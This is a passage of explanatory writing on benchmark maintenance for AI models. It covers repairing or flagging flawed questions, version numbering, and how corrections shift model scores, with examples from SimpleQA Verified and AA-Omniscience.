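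Repairing a question preserves its subject and the expert's work, but it takes more effort. If only the reference answer changes, the team can regrade saved responses. If the wording changes, every system has to answer the new question, and some older systems may no longer be available. The repairer also has to decide what the original question was meant to test.

Marking a question as unresolved works well when nobody can currently settle it. Zhai and colleagues recorded what kind of expert could help with their 689 unresolved questions, so a later team can start there. Marked questions should not count towards the main score, or the warning will have no effect. Some users will still download everything and ignore the labels, so the certified questions should be the default.

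### Keeping scores comparable between versions

Corrections make old and new scores hard to compare. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4 on the original exam and 43.3 on the corrected version, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.0 and 38.8. A reader who compared GPT-5.2's original score with Claude Opus 4.5's corrected score would wrongly put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead by 5.4 points.

Corrections can change a model's score substantially even when its scores on the original and final versions of a benchmark are similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on SimpleQA, and the corrections raised its score to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed another 73 questions that the leading models could all answer, to leave more room for improvement. This lowered the score to 55.6 on the final version, SimpleQA Verified.

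Builders can avoid such confusion by giving each release a version number, never changing a numbered release, and keeping old ones available. They should also run several systems on both versions and publish both sets of scores, because the change can differ greatly between systems. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, scores fell by an average of 2 points but a median of 0.6, so a few models' scores must have fallen much further than the rest.

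That comparison still combines the effects of several changes. Artificial Analysis had corrected or reworded flawed questions, removed ones that were too easy for models or already public, and added new ones. Corrections usually raise scores, while removing easy questions lowers them. Publishing the score after each step, as Haas and colleagues did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, lets readers separate these effects.
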